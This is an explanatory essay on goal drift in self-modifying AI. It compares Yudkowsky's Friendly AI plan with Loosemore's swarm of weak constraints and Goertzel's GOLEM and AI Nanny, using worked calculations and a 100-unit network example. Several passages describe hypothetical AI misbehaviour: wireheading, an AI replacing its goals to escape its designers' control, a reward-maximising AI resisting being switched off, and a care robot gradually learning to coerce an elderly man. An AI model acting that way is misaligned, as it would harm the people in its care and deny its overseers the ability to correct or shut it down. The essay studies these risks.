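# Designs against goal drift: Loosemore's weak constraints, Goertzel's GOLEM and the AI Nanny

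## The plan for an AI with permanent goals, and why some researchers expected drift

Goal drift is the gradual, unintended change of an AI system's goals, through ordinary learning or the system's repeated changes to its own program. A small group of researchers began arguing about it in the early 2000s. They expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and perform the range of tasks humans can, and they expected it to improve itself, perhaps many times. The resulting program might share very little code with the one its makers wrote, so it was unclear whether it would still share their goals.

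Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought an AI could keep its goals as it improved itself. He proposed building a "Friendly AI" whose lasting goals would be benevolent. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel doubted his plan for different reasons and proposed their own designs. Loosemore wanted to spread a system's motivation over a very large number of weak constraints, which are mild preferences that other preferences can outweigh. Goertzel proposed GOLEM, a fixed outer structure that checks each revision of the program inside it. He separately proposed an "AI Nanny", an overseer somewhat smarter than humans that would delay the arrival of anything much smarter. Nobody has built Loosemore's system, GOLEM or the AI Nanny as specified, so most of the case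 for and against them rests on argument.

### Utility functions, goal stacks and self-modification

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. To evaluate an action, an agent with a utility function multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls these numbers "desirability" and gives a worked example. Taking some action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94, so the system takes A. The advantage of A is the difference, 14.81. If an earlier event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29, which comes entirely from A. If the system learns something that lowers the desirability of A to 19, the advantage of A shrinks to 10.06 and the desirability of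 E falls to about 8.35.

E is what Yudkowsky calls a subgoal, something worth having only because of what it leads to, while a supergoal is worth having for itself. Opening the car door is a subgoal of getting into the car, which is a subgoal of driving to work. The system adds and drops subgoals as its picture of the world changes, and nobody in this debate objects to that. The plan was to preserve the supergoals.

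A goal stack is an explicit list of goals that a planner breaks into subgoals and carries out. A household robot told to serve tea puts "boil water" on top of "serve tea", puts "fill the kettle" on top of that, and then works back down, removing each item as it finishes. A system can have both a utility function and a goal stack, since the utility function ranks outcomes and the stack organises the work. Loosemore accepted goal stacks for immediate tasks but objected to designs in which explicit goal statements also supply the motivation. In a passage that a critic quotes in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, a mailing-list reply, he describes a motivational system "distinct from the immediate goal stack".

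Self-modification means a system changing its own program, including the parts that hold or apply its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in versatile enough ways can in principle do this, for example by editing its source code. They describe the basic worry that a highly intelligent system might replace its goals with easier ones and so escape its designers' control.

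### Why a self-improving system would normally keep its goals

Yudkowsky thought this worry overlooked who would decide whether to change the goals. The system has to evaluate a change of goals as it would any other action, and it can only do so using the goals it has now.

Suppose a medical AI whose only goal is to cure patients considers switching to the goal of proving theorems. It predicts that it will cure 100 patients if it keeps its present goal, or cure 5 patients and prove 1,000 theorems if it switches. The switched version would value the theorems highly, but it does not exist yet, so the AI chooses by its present goal, which counts only cures. It therefore keeps that goal, because 100 cures are better than 5.

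In symbols, let U be the present utility function and m a proposed modification. The system adopts m only if

E[U | m] > E[U | no change].

The new utility function that m would install affects the left-hand side because it determines how the modified system will behave, but it plays no part in the scoring. Yudkowsky's own version concerns Friendliness. The AI expects its actions to follow from its goal system, so it expects unfriendly content in the goal system to produce unfriendly events, which are undesirable by its present standards. Supporters often illustrate the argument with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed.

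The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the same case for AI systems in general. A system that changes the description of its goals in the wrong way will spend its whole future failing to serve its current goals, which is a disaster judged by those goals. He therefore expected such systems to be very careful about modifying themselves. There are exceptions. For example, a medical AI would have good reason to switch its goal to theorem-proving if a donor promised a million cures in return. But such cases seem rare enough that the argument still holds by default.

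The 2001 plan allowed the AI's list of goals to change. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to accept changes it judged justified, including corrections to its programmers' mistakes. He wanted the AI to treat the goals they wrote down as evidence about what the right goals are, equivalent to "this programmer thinks this goal is correct", and to revise them as better evidence came in. The part meant to last was a core he described as wanting to be Friendly, which the AI could use to repair the rest.

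He also opposed enforcing goals from outside. He argued that if programmers add inhibitions to a system that does not share their purpose, they will need further inhibitions to protect the first ones, then more to protect those, and every gain in the system's intelligence becomes a threat. "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI", he wrote. This argument is relevant to GOLEM and the AI Nanny because both rely on parts that the system is not supposed to change.

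Yudkowsky proposed a kind of self-repair instead of coercion. If someone replaces an AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one once it notices. It will also write the function again if someone deletes it, because it can see what the function is for. Yudkowsky hoped that the features supporting Friendliness would regenerate in the same way.

A damaged sorting algorithm comes back because the damage doesn't change the standard it is judged by, which is speed. I think the analogy is weakest for supergoals, where the plan needs it most, because damage to a supergoal changes the standard the system would use to recognise the damage. Yudkowsky saw at least part of this difficulty. He conceded that some circularity may be irreducible, since the goal system as a whole evaluates its own parts, and he asked that the whole be able to survive its own evaluation. But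 a goal system that has already shifted might survive that evaluation easily.

By 2010 he wanted something stricter. In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel (2010) quotes him describing a proof that the AI tries to maximise a particular goal function given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property, including the requirement to preserve it, as it modifies itself. The proof would not guarantee a good outcome in the physical world.

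### How goals can change anyway

The argument from present goals covers cases where a system is deciding whether to change its goals and correctly predicts the effects of the change. Many revisions will not meet both conditions. When a system decides to reorganise its memory or speed up its planner, for example, any effect on its goals is a side effect.

Goertzel (2008) had this case in mind when he defined goal drift in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. An AGI starts with a certain top-level goal, modifies its code, and "through inadvertent consequences of the code revisions" ends up with different goals that it never chose.

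Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he described how he thought rapid self-improvement would go by default for an AI whose builders had only shallow insight. The AI would improve itself haphazardly, through changes that were net gains but might introduce value drift, until it was smart enough to guarantee its further improvements. Its values would then freeze forever, including whatever had gone wrong with them by then. He put his hopes in an AI built with deep insight from the start. The two sides disagreed about whether good design of the goal system could rule out drift.

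Goals can drift even in a system that does not edit its own code. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) argue that any learning may change what an AGI effectively pursues. They distinguish four ways this can happen, two of which they call forms of wireheading.

Motivation drift is a real change in what an agent wants. For example, people learn to like mushrooms. They also learn to want money, first as a means to other things and then for its own sake. Acquired goals like these lead some people to pursue wealth or stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. The obvious remedy is to hard-wire the agent's goals and prevent anything else from becoming a goal.

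Hard-wired goals are vulnerable to representation drift, in which the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of the world changes. Someone who decides that cows count as pets will start protecting cows, even though their feelings about pets haven't changed. Herd and colleagues borrow a harder case from Pärnpuu, in which an AI is told to maximise diamonds. A diamond is easy enough to specify as an arrangement of carbon atoms until the AI learns about quarks and deeper layers of reality. A goal like human happiness has no physical description to begin with. An AI that starts by making people happy in conventional ways might conclude, as it learns more, that forcing heroin on them works better. Checking that the goal's text was unchanged would not detect this problem.

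Wireheading means subverting one's own measure of success so that it registers more success than there is. The word comes from a 1969 story by Larry Niven about electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In motivation hacking, the agent edits the part of itself that assigns value. Herd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an implant that produces permanent ecstasy with no side effects. Someone who judges the offer by their current goals would refuse it, because those goals would go unfulfilled, while someone who judges it by the sum of future reward would accept. An AI that judged by future reward could also be dangerous to people, since it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

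In representation hacking, an agent keeps its values but corrupts its picture of the world. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate bunnies instead of keeping real ones alive.

Yudkowsky's argument directly addresses only one of these, motivation hacking, and only in an agent that evaluates predicted states of the world by its current goals. Even for that case, Herd and colleagues do not find the reasoning entirely compelling. Predicting a full world-state for every choice takes vastly more computation than following learned reward signals, and they suspect that a practical system would follow reward signals for at least some of its thinking. Motivation drift falls outside the argument because the agent never decides whether to allow it. Representation drift can look to the agent like a better understanding of the same goal, and representation hacking can occur if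 the goal's definition fails to exclude simulations.

Their remedies also conflict. Hard-wiring the goals eliminates motivation drift and makes hacking less likely, but causes severe representation drift. Letting value spread by association, as it seems to in people, reduces representation drift but brings back the other two problems. They present this as a dilemma and do not claim to have solved it.

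### How much small errors matter

Suppose that each revision leaves the goal intact with probability 0.999, independently of all the others. The chance that the goal survives n revisions is then 0.999 multiplied by itself n times:

P(n) = 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of surviving 100 revisions is about 90%. It falls to 50% after around 693 revisions, about 37% after 1,000, and below 1% after 5,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 revisions, each revision would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred thousand.

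The 0.999 is an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate for a self-improving AGI. The calculation also treats the goal as either intact or lost, when a real goal might shift a little and shift back. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing ever corrects a deviation. A mechanism that caught and reversed 99 out of every 100 deviations would cut the failure rate per revision from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and raise the goal's chance of surviving 1,000 revisions to 0.99. The designs try to supply some correction of this kind.

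In a mailing-list exchange in May 2002, Goertzel compared an AI's goal system to the weather. He wrote that heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and that intuitions about goal systems would probably turn out to be wrong too. He suspected that the real study of the subject would have to wait until researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: supergoal stability* that a mind trying to improve itself makes choices, and that anyone who sees only random drift is missing the forces that make the process more than random.

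He has a point about independence. A competent system would presumably inspect its revisions, learn from its mistakes and get better at both. But this only helps if it checks for the right thing, and Goertzel thought nobody could work out from first principles whether it still would after many revisions.

### What Loosemore and Goertzel predicted

Neither Loosemore nor Goertzel expected his own designs for self-modifying AI to drift, and Goertzel never committed himself to the view that other people's designs would.

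Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, argued that an AI which understands its own motivation modules, and can switch them on and off, is no longer governed purely by the ones it began with. He gave the example of sometimes losing patience with his son and shouting, then regretting it and wishing he could switch the anger off for good. He thought this wish came from self-knowledge alone, not from any further motive. He wrote that the final motivations of an AI in that position were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". This did not alarm him much, because he expected the AI to be slightly inclined to choose compassion for sentient beings.

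Loosemore quotes an objection from Brian Atkins, who asked where exactly in its software an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to override that goal. I find this hard to answer on Loosemore's behalf. A father who regrets shouting at his son presumably also loves him, and that love looks like a motive.

By 2011, Loosemore's website stated that the usual control mechanisms for AI are "inherently unstable", whereas a human-like equivalent, the kind he proposed, "can be engineered to be extremely stable". When a correspondent asked about this passage, Loosemore (2011) answered in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* that an AGI built his way, with a very large number of mutually reinforcing constraints, would not drift even if it could redesign itself. He argued for this claim but reported no experiment.

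In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) dismissed the standard stories of a well-meaning AI that ruins humanity as logically incoherent. He predicted that an AGI with a conventional, unstable design would immediately detect the fault. In the essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he expected it to then modify itself into something less unstable and probably safer.

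Goertzel was much less sure. He had endorsed the 2001 plan, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In the 2008 note he wrote that the practical severity of goal drift "remains unresolved". He suggested there that important goals of the kind humans would want might plausibly survive repeated self-modification, but warned that the mathematics in the accompanying paper proved nothing.

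Two years later he was more optimistic. In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, he conjectured that preserving a formally defined goal might be hard if the system can rewrite everything about itself, but was "probably not that hard" under fairly limited restrictions on self-modification. He had got partway through a proof and put it aside for more practical matters. He also suspected that the really hard problem was updating the goal's content as the world changes while keeping to its spirit. The design he sketched in that paper is an early form of GOLEM. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, presented the developed version and claimed only that it "may be capable" of preserving its initial goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argued for pursuing moderated goal change as well as stability.

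### Three questions for each design

Yudkowsky's plan keeps the core wish to be Friendly fixed while the rest of the system changes, including the goals as written, which remain open to revision. A design that keeps more fixed has less that can drift, but probably also less room to improve or to fix a mistake in the original goals.

Yudkowsky relied on the AI's own judgement to notice and repair a deviation after it happened. Alternatively, a separate component could score each revision, or interactions among the system's parts could pull it back towards its old state.

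In the 2001 plan, the AI's judgement also protects the corrector from change, so a fault in that judgement weakens both the repair and the protection. A corrector might catch 99 deviations in 100 while it works, but if each revision also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling it, the earlier arithmetic gives a 0.37 chance that it still works after 1,000 revisions.

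## How Loosemore's many weak constraints would motivate an AI

Loosemore expected the system's parts to correct goal drift as they interact, in the same process that produces its thoughts. His design has no separate component that looks for drift and reverses it. In his 2014 symposium paper, he called this kind of system a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". He had already described how its motivation would work in the mailing-list message of 2 February 2011.

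### Agents that settle with their neighbours

Loosemore wrote in that message that the thinking part of a human mind is like a swarm of simple agents. Each agent is a small processing element, too simple to have wishes of its own, that keeps adjusting its state to satisfy the weak constraints between it and its neighbours. This process is called relaxation. Loosemore pictured a soup of atoms joining into molecules, where a large molecule stands for something held in working memory, such as the recognition that the object on the table is a cup.

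Outside influences fix the states of some agents. Agents linked to the eye, for example, depend on the light hitting the retina and not on their neighbours. Nearby agents settle into states that fit these fixed ones, and agents further away settle into states that fit the nearby ones. The light keeps changing, so the structures the agents form keep breaking up and forming again. The system never comes to complete rest, but it is always moving towards more stable states.

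Motivation is another source of seeds, alongside the senses, which anchor the system's beliefs about its surroundings. In Loosemore's description, a diffuse set of agents gives the thinking system its wants and steers it towards fulfilling them in ways that fit the motivation system's constraints.

Loosemore gave no worked case, but suppose a household robot built this way notices that an elderly man hasn't taken his pills. Several plans start to form. Holding him down and forcing the pills into his mouth conflicts with agents that represent his distress, his refusal and his trust in the robot, so that plan breaks down before it is complete. Bringing the pills with a cup of tea and explaining what they are for fits nearly all the agents, so that plan keeps developing. The robot never finishes a plan and then checks whether a rule forbids it.

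### The contrast with a planner

The 2014 paper contrasts this design with a "Canonical Logical AI", Loosemore's term for a system that stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, combines them into statements and reasons from those statements by logical rules. Its motivation consists of goal statements written in the same form, machinery that breaks them into subgoals, and an expected utility function to maximize.

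The paper's title comes from a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The computer chooses the drip because it produces the most pleasure, which is the only criterion. A designer could add a penalty for acting without consent, but the outcome would then depend on whether the designer had thought of that penalty and set it correctly.

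Loosemore wanted to avoid any such "single-point-of-failure" encoding of motivation. Some made-up numbers show how spreading it out could help. Suppose a unit stands for the drip plan and switches on if its total input is above zero. The pleasure the plan would bring adds 5. Eighty other active units, for things like consent, distress and what people would say if asked, each subtract 0.1. The total is 5 − 8 = −3, so the plan stays off. If a fault removes twenty of the eighty, the total is −1 and the plan stays off. It switches on only if more than thirty are removed. If a single prohibition of strength 8 replaced the eighty units, one fault that removed it would switch the plan on.

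Redundancy helps only to the extent that the constraints fail independently. If the system learned all eighty from the same misunderstanding of consent, that mistake could make most of them fail at once.

In the essay version of the paper, Loosemore described the two designs as ends of a continuum. AI developers already add sanity checks to their programs to catch plainly silly conclusions. As the checks become more sophisticated, they make up more of the program. Swarm relaxation is at the far end, where sanity checking is all the system does.

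### Where the idea came from

Loosemore took the idea of weak constraints from connectionism, which models thought as the activity of many simple linked units. He cited *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the introductory chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton in a 1986 collection. They argued that people outperform computers at everyday tasks because those tasks require considering many imperfect pieces of information at once, which the brain is suited to do.

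In one of their examples, McClelland wanted to pick up a knob lying on his desk next to his computer terminal, just to the left of a coffee mug. He hesitated because it didn't seem possible, then reached for it and found himself grasping it with his hand upside down. The shape of the knob, the positions of the mug and the terminal, his starting posture and the mechanics of his arm had together determined the movement. If the movement hadn't accounted for all of them, he would have hit something or missed the knob.

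They also discuss a word in which every letter is smudged and could be one of several letters. A reader could identify any letter given the others, but the others are ambiguous too. This looks like a paradox if the reader has to identify the letters one at a time, but not if the reader's visual system considers all the possibilities together, since only one combination fits.

Most of these examples concern perception and movement, but McClelland and colleagues also allowed units to stand for goals and actions, such as the goal of typing a particular letter, with links from goals to subgoals and from actions to muscle movements. This gave Loosemore a modest precedent for using the same mechanism for motivation as for thought. Typing a letter is a much simpler goal than caring about humanity, and McClelland and colleagues described their models as simplified and the field as in its infancy.

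### The goodness function

Neither Loosemore's message nor his 2014 paper contains any equations. The nearest mathematics is in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a later chapter of the 1986 collection, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues. Each unit in the network represents a hypothesis, and its activation, a number between 0 and 1, represents how far the network accepts that hypothesis. A link between two units represents a constraint. The link has a positive weight if the truth of one hypothesis makes the other likely, and a negative weight if they conflict. Larger weights represent stronger constraints.

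The network's "goodness" measures how well its current state satisfies all the constraints together. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a chapter that accompanies a teaching program for these networks, writes it as

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢaᵢ + Σ biasᵢaᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between units i and j. The first sum counts each linked pair once. A pair joined by a weight of 2 adds 2 to the goodness if both units are fully on and nothing if either is off. If the weight is −2, the pair subtracts 2 when both are fully on. The second sum covers evidence from outside the network, and the third covers how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence. Loosemore's anchoring agents correspond most closely to the outside inputs. An input can act as one more weak constraint, or it can "clamp" a unit, forcing it on or off regardless of its neighbours.

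No unit needs to know G. Each one adds up the pushes it receives:

netᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ + inputᵢ + biasᵢ.

A unit raises its activation if the total is positive and lowers it if the total is negative. The total is the rate at which G changes with that unit's activation, so a unit following this local rule never lowers the goodness of the whole network. The physicist John Hopfield established this result in 1982 using the negative of G, which he called energy. This difference in sign is why Loosemore's agents go downhill while these networks go uphill.

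Hopfield's result requires symmetric weights, so that unit i affects unit j as strongly as j affects i, and units that update one at a time or very gradually. If two conflicting units switch on at the same instant, the goodness can fall. Both then switch off, and the cycle can repeat forever. Loosemore never showed that his agents, which may contain active machinery of their own, would meet these conditions, so the result doesn't automatically apply to his design.

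Even when the conditions hold, the network is guaranteed to reach only a local peak, a state that no small change would improve. Rumelhart and colleagues illustrate this with a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Their network has 16 units, eight for each interpretation. Units for the same interpretation support each other and suppress their rivals. The network has 65,536 possible on-off states, but with weak input from the drawing it almost always settles into one of the two sensible interpretations. With strong input it occasionally settles into a third stable state, an impossible cube with two front faces.

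Although the network's behaviour maximizes G, G differs from a utility function because it measures how well the system's current thoughts fit together, not how good outcomes in the world are. The network also doesn't have to calculate G. Loosemore allowed that a swarm system might compute some utilities, provided that they "would not play a pivotal role" in how its state evolves.

### An illustration with 100 units

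A small network shows what it means for constraints to pull a system back. This example is an illustration and not Loosemore's own.

For example, a network of 100 units, each with the value +1 or −1, can store any one arrangement of values as a pattern. Every unit is linked to every other. A link's weight is +1 if its two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they have different values. The pattern satisfies all 4,950 links, so its goodness is 4,950.

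If 49 of the units are flipped, the 51 unflipped units push each flipped unit back towards its old value, while the 48 other flipped units push it to stay flipped, so it goes back. An unflipped unit has 50 others pushing it to stay the same and 49 pushing it to flip, so it doesn't change. Every unit that returns enlarges the majority, and the network recovers the whole pattern.

If 51 units are flipped instead, they are in the majority and cause the remaining 49 to flip too, so the network settles into the exact opposite of the pattern. The opposite also has a goodness of 4,950, because reversing every value doesn't change which units agree with each other. If exactly 50 units are flipped, the first unit to update switches sides and decides the result.

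Both the pattern and its opposite are attractors, states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. The links pull the network toward whichever one is nearer.

An anchor can make the pattern and its opposite unequal in goodness. If every unit gets a steady outside push of strength 20 towards its value in the pattern, as a motivation system might provide, the pattern's goodness rises to 6,950 and its opposite's falls to 2,950. The network now recovers from 59 flips, but 61 still send it to the opposite. To stop the opposite from being stable, the push on each unit would have to exceed 99, which is more than all of the unit's links combined. The anchor would then determine every unit's value, whatever the other constraints were. At least in this network, the opposite pattern stays stable under any motivation weak enough for context to matter.

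The network is much simpler than anything Loosemore had in mind. It can hold only one thought and its reverse, while an AGI would need to stay well-disposed while thinking about countless things. His "large global attractor" would presumably have to be a wide range of states that all share the same motivation.

### Three safety claims

Loosemore drew three conclusions about an AGI that starts out "broadly empathic with the human species" and wants to help people because it feels it belongs with them.

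Loosemore claimed that any new ideas such an AGI developed about how to behave would have to be consistent with its original motivation. A bizarre new motive would violate a significant number of constraints at once, so the system would settle back before the motive took hold. The 100-unit network behaves like this when the disturbance is small. But he didn't say how many violations count as significant. His argument seems fairly strong against a sudden reversal, such as a caring AGI deciding to put everyone on a drip. It is weaker against a new idea that satisfies nearly all of the constraints and violates only a few important ones.

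He also claimed that an AGI given the chance to redesign itself would always want to keep its motivation consistent with the original, so its empathy would not drift. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that a system judges a change of goals by the goals it already has. It contradicts Loosemore's 2005 view that an AI's first motivations would probably not determine its final ones. The claim depends on whether the constraints can keep the system's motivation stable even when the system can rewrite them.

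Finally, Loosemore claimed that random damage would be very unlikely to give the AGI new, violent motivations. He compared the chance of a cosmic ray doing this by striking the motivation module to the chance of one giving a person a fully functional third arm. A working arm needs bones, nerves and muscles in the right arrangement, and he thought a working motive needs a comparable amount of organisation.

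This is the most convincing of the three, and the 100-unit network supports it. If one link in ten is reversed at random, each unit still has about 89 links supporting its value in the pattern and 10 opposing it, so the pattern survives. To replace it with a pattern that differs in half the units, the damage would have to reverse 2,500 particular links and leave the other 2,450 alone. Random damage to the units is also unlikely to do much harm. If each unit independently had a 30% chance of flipping, the chance of 50 or more flipping would be about one in 45,000.

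However, the claim only covers new motives that would take a lot of organisation to build. Damage might weaken the AGI's empathy without replacing it, which seems much easier, and a powerful AGI that was merely indifferent to people could still be dangerous. An opposite motive also doesn't have to be built if the network already contains one, as the 100-unit network does.

### Leaving out selfishness and aggression

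When a correspondent asked whether he was implying that humans are safe, Loosemore replied that they are not, and called this a "mild understatement". He blamed particular parts of human motivation, not the mechanism. On his account, people have several motivational modules, some altruistic and empathic and others selfish or aggressive. Evolution produced the selfish and aggressive ones because it favoured a species that would fight its way to the top. He argued that an AGI would not need them, so its designers could leave them out to produce what he called an "altruistic saint".

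The plan assumes that the modules can be cleanly separated. Michael Wilson, who replied to an early version of the proposal in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, considered it an open question how far the human brain separates motivation from intellect. Separating one motive from another may be even harder. A parent's anger at someone who threatens their child seems to involve both aggression and love, so it isn't obvious which module that anger would belong to.

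This plan also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the design. Loosemore's safety claims rely on spreading motivation over many constraints that reinforce each other, so that no small part of it is critical. The more closely the constraints for empathy and aggression intertwine, the harder it is to remove one without disturbing the other. If they form separate modules, removal is easier, but a fault or a deliberate edit could also remove the whole empathy module. Loosemore could reply that each module might spread its motivation over many constraints and still be separate from the others. That seems possible, but he would need to show how the modules connect.

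Loosemore's best evidence that the general approach works is the human population. In 2014 he counted about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, all of them human, and no logical AIs with human-level general intelligence. If his description of the brain is right, humans show that weak constraints can support general intelligence. But there are no people without the aggressive parts, so the human population can't show whether a mind without them would be stable, or even function.

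### What Loosemore left unspecified

The 2011 message mentions "a very large number" of constraints but doesn't list any. A constraint linking harm to avoidance is an obvious candidate, but surgeons cause some harm in order to help, so other constraints would have to qualify it. Without the list, nobody can check whether a particular harmful plan would violate many constraints or only a few.

Loosemore gave no weights either, and the behaviour of these networks depends heavily on them. In the drip example, eighty constraints of strength 0.1 outweigh a push of 5, but eighty of strength 0.05 do not. The push might also grow as the AGI becomes better at imagining the benefits of a plan, and constraints that were sufficient at first might then fail to outweigh it.

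Loosemore didn't make clear how the AGI would acquire its constraints. He expected its builders to raise it from an infant state while watching for deviations, but he didn't provide a learning rule or say what would count as a deviation. The connectionist models he drew on can learn as a by-product of ordinary processing. If the motivational constraints were also learned this way, experience could gradually change them, even though they are meant to keep the AGI's motives stable. Otherwise, its builders would have to get the constraints right at the beginning.

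The largest gap concerns empathy. Loosemore wrote of an AGI that feels it belongs with humans but did not explain what arrangement of agents would amount to that feeling. A reader of the essay version objected that programmers who try to write down benevolence might write down something else, and that the AI would pursue that something else even after noticing the difference. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the position his essay had already answered. But the objection also applies to swarm systems, because a network restores whatever pattern its links store. If the builders stored a slightly wrong version of empathy in ten thousand constraints, those constraints would preserve the mistake as strongly as they would have preserved the correct version.

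Loosemore didn't think a proof could settle such questions. "Proofs are for mathematicians", he wrote in the 2005 proposal that Wilson quotes. He suggested instead that researchers build small cognitive systems with different motivation systems and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. The researchers would study how stable the systems were, how well they cooperated and how they responded to threats, and perhaps track their "thoughts" for signs of breakdown. Wilson said this part of the proposal did not seem unreasonable in itself, but he considered it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" given the dangers of the work and the difficulty of generalising from small systems to large ones.

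The experiments could at least have shown which constraints and weights produce stable cooperation on a small scale, but Loosemore's later accounts report no results from such experiments. In the essay version, he acknowledged that there was little or no research into using swarm relaxation for a whole AGI. He still predicted that such systems would be "inherently stable in a way that is barely understood today".

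## Whether weak constraints stay stable when the system can change them

Loosemore's "large global attractor" explains why a system would return to its old motivation after something disturbs its thoughts. It doesn't cover changes to the constraints themselves, which determine where the attractor is. A ball nudged inside a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but if someone reshapes the bowl, the ball settles at the new bottom. An AI that can rewrite itself, or that merely learns, can change its constraints and so move the attractor.

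### Moving the attractor one unit at a time

The 100-unit network recovers its stored pattern after as many as 49 units flip. Those flips change the network's state but not its links. Changing the stored pattern itself by one unit means reversing the 99 links between that unit and the others. All 99 links then push the unit towards its new value, so it flips. The network settles one unit away from where it started, with every link satisfied.

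The same process can be repeated with a second unit, then a third, without choosing any unit twice. After 60 changes, the network rests in a state that differs from the original in 60 places, although no step altered more than one unit in a hundred. Its goodness is 4,950 each time it comes to rest, so a system that monitored only how well its thoughts fit together would never detect a problem.

Resetting the units to their original values doesn't undo the change. Sixty of them would then differ from the new pattern, so the network would settle into the new pattern's opposite, which differs from the original in 40 places. The original is no longer a resting state. A steady outside push of strength 20 towards the original pattern doesn't help either, because each altered unit has 99 links pushing the other way.

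In this example, the units are chosen so that the changes add up. If the unit were picked at random each time, some steps would undo earlier ones. On average, about 35 units would differ from the original after 60 steps, and the number would level off near 50. Two patterns chosen by coin toss also differ in about 50 places, so random changes would eventually erase the original pattern, though they wouldn't reverse it.

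Scattered damage to the links leaves the attractor in place. Only coordinated changes can move it, and ordinary learning can produce them. A common learning rule for such networks strengthens the link between two units that agree and weakens the link between two that disagree. If experience holds one unit at a new value for long enough, this rule will reverse that unit's 99 links and leave the other links unchanged.

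The household robot with the pills might learn in this way. It nags the elderly man a little, he takes the pills, and he later thanks it. The constraint that represents his refusal weakens slightly. The next month the robot withholds his newspaper until he takes them, and this also works. Each lesson is small and has some evidence behind it, but after enough of them, holding him down might no longer violate many constraints.

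### Testing the three safety claims

Loosemore's claim that an empathic AGI could only develop ideas consistent with its motivation is plausible while the constraints stay fixed, but even then it depends on how the constraints combine. In an online discussion of his essay, a critic suggested that the AGI might weigh its constraints and decide to sterilise people. Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would have to fail simultaneously and independently for that to happen. He compared this to vision, in which the mind combines a thousand clues in a scene into one interpretation and quickly turns its attention to any clue that strongly conflicts with it.

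The critic replied that intelligent humans have reached every conclusion that Loosemore thought his system would avoid. History supports this. In the twentieth century, officials in several democracies forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people, and some of them believed that they were preventing suffering. By Loosemore's account, those officials were swarm relaxation intelligences. A mistaken theory of heredity seems to have been a major cause of their actions, though Loosemore could blame their selfish or aggressive modules. The critic also doubted the comparison with vision, because a scene usually has one interpretation that fits nearly all the clues, while a moral question may have no answer that fits nearly all the constraints.

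Loosemore also claimed that an AGI redesigning itself would keep its motivation consistent with the original. It could do this reliably if it compared each revision with the original. But it judges each revision by its current constraints, and a system of weak constraints has to tolerate some violations to act at all.

Suppose the 100-unit network accepts any revision that lowers its goodness by less than 5%, as judged by its present links. Changing one unit of the pattern lowers the goodness from 4,950 to 4,752, a loss of 4%, so the network accepts the change. Changing 60 units at once would lower it to 150, a loss of 97%, so the network would reject the change. But it would accept the same 60 changes one at a time, because after each revision the new links give the new pattern a full score.

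A stored copy of the original constraints would reveal the accumulated change, but Loosemore's design doesn't include one. Even with a copy, the AGI would need some lasting reason to prefer the old constraints to the current ones. People often remember views they held at twenty without wanting to return to them. An AGI with good foresight might instead see where a series of changes was heading and refuse the first. That would work for deliberate changes, but not when its motivation changes as an unforeseen side effect of, say, a faster memory.

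Loosemore's claim about cosmic rays is his strongest, because random damage rarely produces coordinated changes. But his comparison with a third arm is less reassuring than it sounds, because a mutation in a single gene, Antennapedia, can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be. The fly already has the instructions for building a leg, so the mutation only has to activate them in the wrong place. If an AGI already contained an organised hostile motive, a similarly small change might activate it.

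Loosemore planned to leave such motives out. But an AGI that works with people has to predict what angry and selfish people will do, so it will need to know in detail how those motives work. Whether that knowledge could become a motive depends on how the system separates its models of other minds from its own motives, which he didn't describe.

### Would a logical AI redesign itself?

Loosemore separately argued that even an AI of the kind he opposed would end up safe. He criticized what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI treats its conclusions as beyond question. He thought the stories about disastrous AIs depended on this assumption.

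A very intelligent logical AI would know many of its own weaknesses. It would know that abstract concepts such as "infelicity" have no sharp boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that its probabilities may be wrong. It would also know that it sometimes has to cut a search short, and that its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. If its programmers told it that the plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip came from a design error, it would have to reply "I don't care" to go ahead. Loosemore argued that this reply contradicts what the AI knows about its own fallibility, and that no coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction.

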